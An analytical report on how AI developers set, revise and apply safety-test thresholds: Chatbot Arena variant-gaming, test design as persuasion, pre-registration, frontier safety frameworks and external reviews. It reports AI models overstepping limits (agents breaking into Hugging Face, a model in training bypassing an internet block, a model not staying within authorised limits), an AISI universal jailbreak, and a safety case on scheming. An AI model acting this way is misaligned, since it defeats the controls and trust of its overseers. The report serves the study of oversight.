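Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site uses these votes to score each model, and the gap between two scores reflects how often one model should beat the other. The scores measure what users prefer and reveal little about safety. But the leaderboard provides unusually good evidence of what happens when a company can take a test many times and publish one result.

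Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and traced anonymous models to their makers. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had tested ten. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they abandoned.

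Each score reflects both a model's quality and some luck, because different voters would have given a slightly different result. The highest of several scores therefore tends to overstate its model's quality. To estimate this effect, Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated a group of variants with an average score of 1,200. Their figures are inconsistent. They report in a summary that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text that 20 variants raise it by about 50.

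They then tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the size of the simulated gain depended on the spread of scores the researchers had chosen. It calculated that testing 50 variants would add about 11 points once each had 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that the two identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider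 could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

LMArena is right about the simulation and about the margins of error, which were around 20 points either way. But margins that wide also let a company raise its score by testing many variants and picking the best. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. LMArena's lower figure assumes more votes, which would reduce the random error. Giving every company the same right to test 50 variants would make the ranking fairer, but it wouldn't make the winning scores more accurate.

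New votes also correct only part of the problem. A company that tests many variants may find one that Arena's users really do prefer, and that variant will keep its advantage after new votes are collected. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because the site has helped the company find its best model. Singh, Nan and colleagues worry that such a model may be good at Arena without being better in general. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

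Both sides have a stake in the argument. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh, Nan and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants. LMArena planned a milder change. If a company tested more than ten models at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

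A developer could remove the benefit of a lucky result on a safety test by choosing the release version first and then testing it again on new material. If the developer had trained its variants to do well on a particular kind of test, it would also need a different kind, such as a held-out test whose questions the developer had never seen.

### Designing a test to persuade

A developer can gain from its choice of test even if it runs the test only once and publishes everything. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case and must report the findings honestly to a judge. The judge understands exactly how the investigation works, but the prosecutor can still raise the number of convictions by choosing an investigation that always implicates the guilty and sometimes implicates the innocent.

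The same reasoning applies to release decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 models are safe, and a reviewer will approve a model only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. With no test, every model has a 60% chance of being safe, so the reviewer approves none. A perfect test would pass only the 60 safe models. The developer can get more models approved with a test that passes all the safe models and one in six of the unsafe ones. About 67 models then pass, of which 60 are safe, so a model that passes is exactly 90% likely to be safe.

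If *s* is the share of models that are safe and *t* is the confidence the reviewer requires, the largest share of unsafe models that can pass is

*s*(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *s*)*t*]

With *s* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.9, this is 0.06 divided by 0.36, or one in six.

The developer gains 67 releases from this test, but the public gains nothing, even though the reviewer has made no mistake. A reviewer who is only just willing to approve a model with a 90% chance of being safe must think that one unsafe release does as much harm as nine safe releases do good. The harm from the 6.7 unsafe models therefore cancels out the benefit of the 60 safe ones, and the public is no better off than if the reviewer had approved nothing.

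A reviewer can get more from the test by requiring more confidence that a model is safe than it needs to justify approval. If the reviewer required 99% confidence, only one unsafe model in 66 could pass, and the public would keep about 91% of the benefit of a perfect test. But the reviewer would have to stick to this rule even when a model that was 95% likely to be safe looked worth approving. Developers who expected the reviewer to give in would have no reason to design a better test.

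No developer can tune a test this precisely, because nobody knows exactly what share of unsafe models would pass a given test. That uncertainty may make matters worse, because a reviewer could underestimate the share. If half of the unsafe models really passed the test in the example while the reviewer believed one in six did, a model that passed would be only 75% likely to be safe. Weak elicitation and short deadlines can raise the share of unsafe models that pass without any change to the published questions.

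### When an unsafe model is still worth submitting

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the test is chosen before anyone knows whether the product is good, but a company often already has a fair idea. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies an applicant that knows how good its product is and a regulator that does not, with drug approval as the example. The regulator announces its standard of proof, and the applicant then decides whether to run a trial and how large to make it.

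The applicant's expected profit is

(reward × chance of passing) − (fixed cost + cost per patient × number of patients)

A company applies if its expected profit is zero or more, so one that knows its product is bad will still apply if the false-pass rate times the reward is at least the cost of testing. With a $10 million test and a $1 billion reward, the false-pass rate must be below 1% to deter such a company. At 2%, its expected reward would be $20 million, twice the cost of the test.

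A company with a product worse than the existing ones will also choose the smallest trial the rules allow, because a larger trial costs more and is harder to pass by luck. A company with a good product may be willing to pay for more patients, because a larger trial is more likely to detect the benefit. A regulator that sets a minimum size therefore deters bad applicants by raising their costs and lowering their chances of passing.

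Hossain and colleagues compared their model with data on three major categories of drugs and found that the usual 5% standard fitted well with the median revenue in those markets. This does not establish that the standard deters companies with bad drugs. The model assumes that the regulator knows each applicant's costs and likely revenue, and that nobody fakes the data. It also shows that if the standard is too strict, a company with an effective drug for a small market may never apply.

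Deterrence is harder for AI because many tests are cheap. A drug company has to recruit and treat patients, whereas an AI developer can often run automated questions overnight. If a test costs $100,000 and release is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.01% to deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe. Measuring a rate that low would require an enormous number of models already known to be unsafe. The cost of training does not add to the deterrent, because the developer has already spent that money by the time of the test.

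Cheap tests also make it practical to try again. With a 1% false-pass rate and independent attempts, a developer would need 100 tries on average to get a pass. Those tries would cost as much as the $1 billion reward if each cost $10 million, but only $10 million in total if each cost $100,000. Hossain and colleagues say their approach discourages people from hunting for a favourable result only "insofar as data collection is costly".

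A regulator could instead make failure expensive. If each failed test cost the developer about $10 million, through a fine, a lost deposit or the embarrassment of a published result, a $100,000 test with a 1% false-pass rate would deter developers from submitting unsafe models about as well as a $10 million test. Anurag Singh and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their licensing system. But a small developer with a safe model might not be able to risk $10 million, especially if it feared that a faulty test would fail the model. The penalty could also discourage tests that developers run for their own information, so it should apply only to the formal test that decides release.

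A slow test can also deter developers, because the sales they lose while waiting for a result cost them more than running the test. Developers with safe models would lose sales too, and they would rightly complain if a regulator used delay as a punishment.

### Fixing the test and threshold in advance

Medical researchers have faced selective reporting for decades. One remedy is registration, in which researchers publicly state before a trial what they will measure and which result matters most. Readers can then compare the published paper with the plan.

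In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared trials from before and after it became usual for researchers to register their main measure in advance. The 55 large trials tested treatments to prevent or treat heart disease, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, whose main measures had been registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

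Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers could have presented some of these benefits as the main result. This supports the idea that part of the earlier trials' success came from choosing the measure after seeing the data.

The study cannot show how large that part was. Every trial in the later group had registered and none in the earlier group had, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes between the two periods. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better, and researchers may already have found the easiest improvements. Trial methods may also have become stricter. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry funding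 was unrelated to the chance of a positive result. A stronger study would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

An AI developer could register a deployment test by filing a dated plan with an outside body before seeing any results. The plan would have to cover every choice that can bias the test.

| What the developer records before testing | What it prevents |
|---|---|
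| The harm, who might cause it and which users are at risk | Dropping a hazard after a bad result |
| The model version, and which later changes require a new test | Testing one model and releasing another |
| Elicitation methods, tools, computing budget and minimum time | Ending the search for dangerous abilities early |
| The number of tasks, and of attempts at each task | Choosing a test small enough to pass by luck |
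| How to score cheating and faulty tasks | Changing the scoring to suit the result |
| When testing will stop, and how many repeats the rules allow | Repeating the test until the model passes |
| The threshold, and what will happen on either side of it | Moving the pass mark afterwards |
| A commitment to report every registered test, even an abandoned one | Publishing only the passes |

OpenAI's indicative thresholds already do part of this, though its advisory group still has discretion to decide what the scores mean. Some discretion is necessary, because a new model may do something that nobody planned for. A registered plan could let the developer add tests or tighten the threshold at any time, but require a dated explanation and outside agreement before the developer drops a test or relaxes the threshold.

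A public plan could also help developers train models to pass, or give useful hints to someone who wants to build a weapon. The developer could instead publish only the general design and deposit the questions in sealed form. The outside body could later confirm that the developer had used those questions.

Registration would do a lot to prevent selective reporting and repeated attempts if someone checked for unregistered tests. It would not prevent a developer from registering a weak test. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example commits to the investigation in advance and reports the result honestly, but still gets the extra convictions. Someone without a stake in the release would have to decide whether the registered test was strict enough.

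## How developers have set, revised and applied their own thresholds

A developer can also rewrite the safety framework it uses to judge its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks that differ in how exact their thresholds are, who applies and changes them, and whether a rival's behaviour can justify a lower standard.

### What the frameworks promise

xAI set the most exact threshold of the five. In August 2025 it ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that puts pressure on models to state things they believe are false. This account comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. An exact threshold is easy to check, but it may still be lenient.

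The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mixes exact and loose wording. A model crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts this threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year, so if normal progress multiplied effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Someone at Anthropic still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The threshold for known biological and chemical weapons has no number and depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

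*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the framework (PF), objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". It also credits OpenAI with giving much more attention to models that pursue unintended goals inside the company.

Gallagher quotes Google's promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google itself judges what is meaningful. Meta's February 2025 framework set the threshold at whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so a dangerous model could stay below it if another company's model already offered the same help.

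At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means. At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say. Both companies' decisions depend on the staff who do the underlying work, and the position of those staff at OpenAI is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

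Developers need to do little more to change their rules than to apply them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can object but has no veto over the policy. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice. OpenAI sends proposed changes to its advisory group and then to its leadership, much as it does with releases.

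### What a rival's conduct permits

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, because a company can keep lowering its standards as a competitor's fall, provided they stay slightly higher. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its recommended protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

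Anthropic's clauses about competitors mostly set out when it must be stricter. The first two promises in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
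| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This may be the usual case when leads are as short as they have been since 2024. The first two promises also apply only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about its competitors, and competitors keep much of that evidence secret.

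### Scoring the frameworks

The research group SaferAI tried to measure how much companies commit to in their frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each framework on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

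They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall figure for such a company is 54%. The plain average of the four areas is 53.75%, which suggests that each area counts for about a quarter of the total.

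The last column shows that stronger promises are practical, because some developer has already made each of them. The gap is largest in governance, even though other industries have long experience there. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk is tolerable, the criterion closest to an acceptance threshold.

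The low totals partly result from the standard used. The criteria come from a framework that SaferAI's own staff helped to write, and mature industries took decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

Scoring a company's published policy cannot show whether the company follows it. A developer could raise its score by promising an internal audit it never holds, while another might run careful audits without publishing the fact. A developer with a high score can also revise its policy later. Anthropic had the best score in 2025, then rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment for which it was best known.

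### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The purpose was to set the next rules before a model was close enough to make them burdensome.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not defined ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that Anthropic had also originally promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model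 approaching the next level, and that these were missing.

Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven weeks before the release. Its changelog for 31 March 2025 records the decision and the reason for it, which was that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. The reason is sensible, since a model may be dangerous in biology long before it can automate research, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not write the next test for each ability separately. On its website, Anthropic described the March changes as "minor updates" and did not mention the dropped promise, which readers could find only in the changelog or a marked-up copy of the policy.

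In this case, Anthropic changed a promise before it would have broken it. That does not show that Claude Opus 4 was unsafe or that tests for ASL-4 would have delayed it. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, but because it had not set the tests in advance, outsiders had less to check that judgement against.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced this with a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

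Anthropic argues that the public cares about total risk, not about the risk from one company. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to be prepared. The argument depends on how much a pause would change what rivals do. A leading company that pauses may also persuade a government or a competitor to act, and Anthropic gives that possibility little weight.

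Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If a positive test result would halt the company, everyone who runs or interprets the test has a reason to hope for a negative one. A milder consequence could make them more honest, but it also gives the test less influence over the release.

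Events before and after the rewrite fit this account. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that this was increasingly hard to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met the revised threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

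Anthropic may have found the announcement easier to make because it no longer triggered an automatic pause. But the company had other reasons to make it. It was about to sell shares and had to avoid misleading investors, and five days earlier METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving some abilities about twice as fast as a year before, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported.

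The rewrite also added new requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks, and set public safety goals. Staff can report breaches anonymously. These duties make the company's reasoning easier to criticise, but they do not replace a promise to stop.

Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to concentrate on the gravest risks and will deal with legal requirements elsewhere. That is a reasonable drafting choice, but it puts the more detailed promises in the voluntary policy, which the company can more easily change.

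### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project accuses three other developers of failing to follow rules that were in force at the time.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of its 2025 framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards for models that could also act independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. The earlier commentary on the framework, written before anyone had a stake in this model, had also read it as Midas does.

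OpenAI's reading may reflect what its staff intended, since a model that can't work alone for long has less chance to do damage unprompted. But if the company couldn't measure the model's ability to work alone for long periods, it couldn't show that the model lacked it. In other cases, OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The case is good evidence that the rule was unclear or wasn't followed, but it reveals little about how dangerous the model was.

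On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini model reason for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told Midas that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations still applied, and later said that additional evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Midas infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

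That inference is plausible but unproven, because more time to reason can raise a score without a new model. Google's first reply would not settle the matter even if it were accurate, because Google's rule applied to any "material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles looks like one. The second reply, if true, might satisfy the rule, since Google had promised to carry out evaluations, whereas Midas had asked whether it had published them. Midas did establish that for seven days the public could not tell whether Google had followed its rule.

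One week after adopting a 50% limit for dishonesty on MASK, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher responds that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, because such models often act with less supervision. xAI could also have written an exemption for coding models into the framework when it adopted the limit.

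A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that score would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so it could not show that the true rate was below 50%. A developer that took the 50% limit seriously would want a score clearly below it.

Midas campaigns for stronger rules, and Gallagher chose cases that support its position. The three disputes cannot show how often companies break their frameworks, but they do show that when a dispute arises, the developer's own interpretation applies at the time of release.

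### When developers have held back

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. Its tests suggested that the model might help novices to make biological weapons, and the company called its decision "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Anthropic left one promise unfulfilled in this release, but it also chose caution when it was unsure about its own model. It paid for classifiers that screen conversations, stronger security and rewards for people who found ways past the safeguards.

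On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. In between, it halted one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing.

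Some of this caution followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this incident and the early results on Astra as reasons for its new safeguards, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI would have done in response to the test results alone.

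OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as it had announced on 18 August. Two weeks later, it rated Astra "Critical" and explained in the same post which safeguards a model with that rating required. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI was deciding part of the standard for a level when a model at that level was nearly ready for customers.

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that defenders could use it first. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts delaying Mythos among several choices that show the company's good faith. thezvi agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. A restricted release can also help a company commercially if it builds anticipation or saves scarce computing power.

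The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The restriction on Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, but not that a written threshold made it do so.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer example of a deployment test stopping a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved a public launch planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI gave the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company has not published a pass mark for this behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or what it must achieve before release.

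OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training bypassed a block on internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported.

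Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. A typical leading model has recently stayed ahead for only seven weeks, so a six-week delay could weaken Anthropic's competitive position.

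Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and says it may lengthen the wait. Amodei, its chief executive, recommended in the same essay that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer that acts alone gives up more than one whose rivals wait too.

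These cases are evidence that developers do not always put a launch first. In most of them, though, managers could have chosen not to hold back. The public also hears mainly about restraint that companies announce and breaches that watchdogs can detect from outside, so the number of known cases of either is weak evidence of how developers usually behave.

### Telling better knowledge from a convenient date

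Developers need to revise their frameworks as they learn which tests mislead and which dangers they overlooked. But a company under pressure to release a model can give the same reasons for changing theirs. Five of Anthropic's revisions made some requirement less demanding or harder to trigger, and the company's relatively full records let readers see what else was happening at the time.

| Revision | What was happening | Anthropic's reason |
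|---|---|---|
| October 2024: regular tests every six months instead of three | It had just finished a round of tests three days late | Short intervals led to rushed, poorer tests |
| March 2025: no more promise to define the next level in advance | Release of Claude Opus 4 seven weeks later | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Release of Claude Opus 4 eight days later | The main dangers at this level do not depend on employees stealing the model |
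| February 2026: no more unconditional pledge to pause | It had recently found a threshold hard to rule out | Pausing alone might not reduce the total risk |
| July 2026: a narrower threshold for automated research | AI was doing a growing share of its research | The threshold should capture accelerating progress, not AI help that merely offsets a slowdown |

The timing of a revision alone proves little. If a company releases a major model every three months, a revision made on a random day has about a 57% chance of falling in the seven and a half weeks before a release, and a 9% chance of falling in the last eight days. The May 2025 change is therefore more suspicious than the March one, but it could also be innocent, because a company may not examine a security standard closely until it is about to apply it.

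The reasons for the changes also differ. Anthropic could support the October 2024 change with its own experience, and it had disclosed that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The February 2026 rewrite rested mainly on a judgement about competitors. That judgement was not a new finding about the danger, nor does it prove that a particular launch was due. If Anthropic narrowed the research threshold in July 2026 to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed, because four months later the company declared that it had met the threshold. Anthropic has also tightened its rules, for example by adding a threshold in 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes.

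A company that wanted others to believe its reasons for revising a threshold could keep a few more records. It already has the most useful ones: which models were in training or awaiting release when staff proposed the change, how those models had tested, and when the company planned to launch them. For each model, it could also record what the old and new rules required. If the requirements were the same, the revision could not have been made to let that model through. If they differed, a reader would want to see the evidence for the change and the date staff first had it, since a finding made the week before would look different from one left unused for a year until a launch was near.

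The records should also name who proposed the change and preserve any objections from staff. The company could deposit the full record with an outside body and publish only a summary, as with a registered test plan. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had grown weaker without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or retreating from it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already provides part of such a record for the company's safety goals, with the original wording, target date and outcome of each goal completed or meaningfully changed.

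Developers could also remove much of the motive by applying a looser rule only to models whose training began after the change. A model already close to release would have to meet the old standard. This would sometimes delay a safe model because of a rule that everyone now thought mistaken, so developers would need a way to ask for an exception. Someone with no stake in the launch would have to decide, because the conflict of interest would return if developers granted their own exceptions.

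## What external reviewers do and what they have found

External reviewers already check some of the choices that a developer with a stake in release would otherwise judge alone. Some test a model before launch, and others examine the developer's argument that the model is safe. Reviewers can also assess a whole company, or work inside it with access to its systems, staff and documents, which is called an embedded assessment.

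| Form of review | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer produces | Choices it can check | Choices it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | A version of the model, with or without safeguards | Scores and weaknesses | Elicitation, the developer's own scores, the strength of safeguards | Changes made after the test, the acceptance threshold |
| Reviewing a risk report or safety case | The developer's argument and evidence | Gaps and doubtful steps | The threat model, the choice of tests, the reading of results | Whether the company works as it claims, the acceptance threshold |
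| Assessing a company | Internal models and private information about their use | A judgement of risk across the company | Internal use and monitoring | Matters the company keeps back, individual releases |
| Embedded assessment | Access close to an employee's | Weaknesses in live systems | Whether safeguards and procedures work in practice | Whether to fix the weaknesses, the acceptance threshold |

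A reviewer may show that a safeguard fails or that an argument is flawed. The developer then decides whether the problem is worth a delay.

### Testing GPT-5.5 before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the abilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. It rated the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model failed a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had solved. According to The Decoder, it got stuck on the ordinary computing steps before the control system.

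These results do not show how GPT-5.5 would perform against a real company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also warned that ordinary users might not have access to the abilities it measured.

AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for an OpenAI model's safeguards, meaning a single method of getting past the model's refusals on many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it from finding out whether the updates worked.

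OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Blocking known attacks is a lower standard than withstanding another six hours of experts searching for a new one. Transformer accepts that the updated safeguards may hold, and that OpenAI can still catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts. But AISI's last confirmed result was that the safeguards failed, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

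OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the test, which improved the model's protection. The test could not show whether OpenAI had chosen the right requests to block, because it used OpenAI's own list. AISI also had no power to delay the launch until it could repeat the attack.

Other outside testers measure only a model's capabilities. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters for biological content. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's fixed questions. It also did well on tasks that required it to carry out work, though SecureBio found those results less conclusive. A test like this is a good check on a developer that has put too little effort into eliciting a model's capabilities, but it provides no evidence about whether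 the filters would stop a customer from using them.

### Reviewing Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that to do such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both steps are right, the company does not have to prove that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder.

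Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining a Google DeepMind safety case, and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind clarified the case's main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then drew up a model of the system and worked out several ways it could cause severe harm, to compare with Google DeepMind's own threat model. Two of them checked every step of the argument for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that a step holds. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. The team also developed three arguments against the safety case.

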